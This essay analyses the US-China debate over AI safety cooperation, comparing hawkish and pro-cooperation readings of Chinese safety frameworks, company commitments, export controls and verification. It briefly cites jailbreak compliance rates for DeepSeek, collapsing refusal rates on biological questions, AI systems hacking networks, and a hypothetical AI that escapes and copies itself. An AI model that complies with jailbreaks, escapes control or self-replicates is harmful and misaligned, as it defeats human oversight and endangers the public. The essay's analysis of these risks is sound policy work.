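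Among the hawks, Remler (2026) deals most directly with Framework 2.0, in *Red Lines*, also for CNAS. He points out that TC260's "safety risks" include challenges to the existing social order and supply chain safety. He concludes that China's AI governance "is not about safety in the Western sense" and serves political control. He calls the pro-cooperation position within the AI safety community "willfully ignorant" of how the Party uses AI safety as an instrument of state power.

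Remler and the Foreign Affairs article both describe TC260's Framework 2.0 accurately, but they cite different entries from it. The document lists both threats to the social order and AI seizing control. Remler also leaves most of the research on uncontrolled AI to others because he is interested in risks that come from Communist Party rule, so the passages that impress advocates of cooperation are largely outside his subject.

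Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* does not mention the AIIA commitments or any other Chinese safety statement. He published the essay in January 2025, about a month after DeepSeek signed the commitments.

Amodei expects AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to require millions of chips. If export controls keep China from getting those chips, only the United States and its allies will have such systems, at least for a time. If the controls fail, both sides will have them, and China might put more of its talent and money into military uses and take the lead. He says that he doesn't see DeepSeek's researchers as adversaries, but that they are "beholden to an authoritarian government". If he is right, even a sincere promise from DeepSeek would not reassure him, since the government could overrule the company.

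### What changed in 2026

By May 2026 Amodei's company, Anthropic, had started to discuss Chinese safety practice. Its *2028* (2026) acknowledges that more researchers in China's laboratories and policy community are worried about AI safety, but says their concern has not led to practices on a par with American ones. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks.

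Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts but thinks the talks are most likely to succeed if the United States is far ahead. It wants democracies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

In June, Amodei wrote that the measures he had supported earlier, such as export controls and transparency laws, "are not enough". The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* found that he still imagined cooperation mainly among democracies. By September he was calling for tighter chip controls and slower development of frontier models.

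His proposals changed more than his view of China did. The main reason he gave for the new urgency was the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model, not anything Beijing had published.

Some advocates of cooperation have lowered their expectations. In January 2025, Singer hoped that more Chinese companies would join the Seoul commitments and help build an informal international consensus. Eighteen months later, Sheehan thought that mutually binding, enforceable agreements were probably impossible for now. By contrast, GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), from a security policy centre in Geneva, argues that the major powers are beginning to agree on the most catastrophic risks.

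The United States now seems more worried about AI than China is. Business Report's *The US and China diverge*, summarising a New York Times article, describes growing anxiety in the United States after AI systems hacked computer networks, and proposals to slow development. China has generally seen AI as manageable, with benefits that outweigh its risks. Tse was answering Americans who wanted to race because they thought China didn't care about the risks, but in 2026 some of the Americans who want to slow down have to persuade China to do the same.

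### Whose concern is it?

Hawks can accept that the Chinese texts' drafters mean what they write and still doubt that it matters. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called the creation of CnAISDA a victory for "policy entrepreneurs" who had long warned about catastrophic risks. That suggests insiders had to win others over and the leadership was not already convinced. Remler adds that the Party tolerates no independent centres of power, so experts would have influence only as long as the Party found them useful.

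Advocates can reply that experts in such a system could hardly publish national frameworks against the leadership's wishes. Tse's examples also include Xi and Ding themselves.

But Remler's picture of the Party makes the leadership's inaction look worse. If no Chinese company can refuse the Party, leaders who feared runaway AI could order companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that such an order would serve the Party's interests, because it is cheap and an AI catastrophe would hurt both China's people and its rulers. It would also make China's appeals for cooperation more credible. The author does not expect American leaders to take Premier Li Qiang's speeches on safety seriously while Chinese companies behave as they do.

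This is a good argument, although governments often neglect cheap and useful measures for more ordinary reasons, such as bureaucratic delay. China's state planner has promised a duty to disclose risks and incidents, which suggests that the country may be moving toward such measures.

Whose concern matters also depends on the kind of cooperation. To compare testing methods, American scientists need Chinese counterparts who understand the danger and have permission to talk about it. An agreement on limits requires China's leadership. The Foreign Affairs article attributes the failure of the 2024 Geneva talks partly to Washington sending technical experts while Beijing sent diplomats. It suggests including people from CnAISDA next time. A hawk could agree that this would improve the conversation and still doubt that it would affect what the Party does.

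### Do promises count without thresholds?

Remler gives an example of what can go wrong when companies publish no thresholds. Chinese developers' models became much worse at refusing harmful biological questions when the companies moved to reasoning models. On one benchmark, the refusal rate fell from 98% to 6% for Tencent's models, from 96% to 7% for ByteDance's, and from 34% to less than 1% for MiniMax's.

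All three companies signed the AIIA commitments, and MiniMax also signed the Seoul commitments. But the AIIA commitments set no minimum refusal rate below which a company should hold a model back. If a company had publicly promised not to release a model with a rate below 90%, for example, it would have had to fix the problem before release or visibly break its promise.

According to Remler, the rates recovered only after public benchmarks had exposed the collapse. He suspects that companies adjust their models to match published scores instead of building in safety from the start. An advocate of cooperation could draw the more hopeful conclusion that, if Remler is right about the cause, outside testing improved Chinese models quickly without anyone having to trust the companies or negotiate an agreement.

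Remler also writes that several Chinese developers signed international commitments to limit the use of their systems for biological weapons and then introduced few or no safeguards. If he means the Seoul commitments, his description is inaccurate, because those commitments name no particular weapon. But his complaint about missing safeguards does not depend on that description.

The Foreign Affairs article gives an example of China turning international norms into rules. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of newborn twins. The government first hailed this as a breakthrough, but punished him after scientists around the world protested. It later outlawed unauthorised editing of genes that people pass on to their children, required central approval for research on human gene editing, and set up a national ethics committee.

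Hawks will notice that the rules came after the harm, and that the article says only that they match Western rules "on paper". The precedent is encouraging if the first serious AI accident is small enough to learn from, but much less so if the accident is an AI system that has escaped and is copying itself.

### Two complaints about double standards

Each camp accuses the other of treating China and the West unequally. Elmgren and colleagues note that compliance with the Seoul commitments is patchy around the world, so advocates can object when hawks criticize only Chinese companies for missing frameworks. Several Western companies have also weakened their promises to stop.

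Remler complains of the opposite, that Western researchers concentrate so heavily on American systems that they give Chinese developers "a free pass". A February 2026 study of how AI agents could help with biological weapons, for example, tested only models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

Both complaints can be fair, because advocates are comparing how well companies keep their promises, while Remler is comparing how closely outsiders examine the companies' models. Closer testing of Chinese models would address his complaint and also help advocates, who need to know which safeguards are missing. Remler wants the US government to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each release of an advanced Chinese model.

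Hawks might still say that a broken promise by an American company matters less, because American companies operate under the rule of law, and courts and legislators can intervene. The rule of law helps only if the law covers the danger, and where it does not, an American company's promise to halt is as voluntary as a Chinese company's.

Testing models from both countries the same way avoids some of this argument. Anthropic cites a US government test in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. The comparison is fair, but R1-0528 is from 2025, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 resisted public jailbreaks considerably better in 2026.

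Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that describing AI development as a race distorts debate in the US and China and undermines cooperation. Anthropic competes with the companies it criticises, and Concordia AI has an interest too. These interests are a reason to check both sides' claims, but they do not make the figures wrong.

### Would a worried China hold back?

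A government can sincerely fear a technology and still rush to build it if it is more afraid that a rival will build it first. How much China's concern matters therefore depends on how its leaders see the AI race. The table shows three simplified possibilities.

| What Beijing believes | If the US holds back | If the US races | Value of knowing that Beijing is worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning matters more than safety | China races | China races | Low |
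| Restraint is best, but only if both sides hold back | China holds back | China races | High |
| Some safety work is worth doing regardless | China does the work | China does the work | Moderate, since it shows which work to expect |

Drexel's view is closest to the first row, and Sheehan's to the third. Sheehan's view is convincing on testing and monitoring, which are fairly cheap and protect the country that does them, but less convincing on halting a model that might give its owner a large advantage.

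Ding's remark about brakes also fits the third row. A government that agreed with him would invest in safety research without necessarily slowing down. Tse is right that the remark contradicts the idea that China doesn't care, but it gives little reason to expect restraint.

Anthropic worries that a close race would weaken safety in both countries, as companies hurry to release models and governments avoid regulation for fear of falling behind. With a large lead, the United States could take the time to be careful.

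But the same lead could make China less careful. Singer and Sheehan's account of China's policy cycles suggests that Beijing relaxes its rules when it feels behind. If so, widening the gap could encourage the behaviour that hawks fear. A hawk might answer that a careless China would do less damage if it lacked enough chips. That depends on how far behind China is, and GLM-5.2 trailed by only about six months.

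### What is an unverifiable promise worth?

Outsiders cannot easily confirm that a lab has stopped training a dangerous model, so hawks give almost no weight to a Chinese promise to stop. Beijing could doubt an American promise for the same reason.

Sheehan agrees that trust is unrealistic, but he doesn't think talks require it. He wants each side to gain confidence in the other's understanding of the risks, rather than in its intentions. He argues that without any information, leaders in each country will assume the other is sacrificing safety to win, and that this belief makes racing more attractive.

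Some help is useful even if the other side promises nothing. During the Cold War, according to the Foreign Affairs article, American scientists told the Soviet Union about technologies for preventing the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The Soviet leadership had its own reasons to want control over its weapons, so the United States did not have to rely on Soviet goodwill.

Hawks can object that AI is different because safety research often makes a model more useful. A method that makes an agent follow instructions more reliably would also help an army that uses such agents. Sheehan accepts that safety and capability are hard to separate, but he suggests that Americans should probably want even their adversaries to adopt a technique that makes a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable.

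Remler would find that hard to accept. He writes that the most effective policies "degrade China's overall capacity to develop and use AI". On that view, even a small gain in capability is harmful, because it could help China with weapons, surveillance and industry at once. Sheehan's percentages are only illustrative, so they don't show which real techniques would be worth sharing. Better evidence about Chinese intentions wouldn't settle this either, since the two disagree about how much a more capable China would harm the United States.

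Americans can verify promises about released models by downloading an open Chinese model and testing whether it refuses dangerous requests. Promises about what a company does during training or with its internal models are much harder to verify, and these matter most for loss of control.

### Which mistake would cost more?

In the hawks' worst case, the United States wrongly trusts China, which then gets the chips it needs, catches up and gains military dominance. But if the United States wrongly refuses to cooperate, both countries may fail to prevent a disaster they could have prevented together. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* adds that an aggressive American approach could trigger a conflict and block progress towards a global safety framework.

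People who agree on how likely China is to keep a deal can still disagree about accepting it if they differ on which mistake would be worse. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that two people see a 40% chance that China would honour a deal in which the United States loosens its chip controls. The first thinks accepting a deal that China breaks would be three times as bad as refusing one it would have kept. She should accept only if she is more than 75% confident that China would honour the deal, so she refuses. The second thinks refusing wrongly would be three times as bad, so he needs to be only more than 25% confident, and he accepts.

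New evidence might not settle the disagreement. If TC260 published an excellent Framework 4.0, and a hawk and an advocate of cooperation both raised their confidence that Chinese concern about frontier risk is real to 60%, the hawk would still reject cooperation and the advocate would still favor it.

Misplaced trust would do much less harm in a conversation about testing methods than in chip sales. If a China hawk thinks that harm is only a fifth of the harm from wrongly refusing to talk, she should take part as long as she puts the chance of Chinese good faith above about 17%. She can therefore support talks and oppose chip sales without changing her mind about China.

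Several positions combine cooperation with competition. Anthropic wants tighter controls as well as dialogue, and Drexel wants discreet diplomacy alongside a larger American lead. Sheehan, from the cooperation camp, opposes trading chips for safety promises. The two camps therefore disagree less about talks than their rhetoric suggests. They disagree most about how hard the United States should try to hold China back.

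### The same reading and opposite policies

Anthropic and the Foreign Affairs article both describe growing concern in China that has not yet led to comparable safety practices, and both cite the same jailbreaking figures for DeepSeek. Anthropic uses the figures to argue for keeping China well behind in AI. The Foreign Affairs article uses them to argue for working with China, because a poorly protected Chinese model can hurt Americans too. If the next Chinese model did worse on jailbreaking tests, both arguments would be stronger.

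Amodei's case for export controls would be just as strong, and perhaps stronger, if Chinese researchers solved the problem of loss of control and TC260 could delete that risk from its next framework. The Party would then have powerful AI that reliably did what it wanted, including in surveillance and war. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticises this fear of a more advanced authoritarian China. This dispute is about politics, and reading TC260's frameworks could not resolve it.

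Sheehan's argument can also hold if the texts are read sceptically. Even if a government put growth first and had written its frameworks partly for show, he would still want to exchange safety methods with it, as long as its officials were willing to discuss the technical problems seriously.
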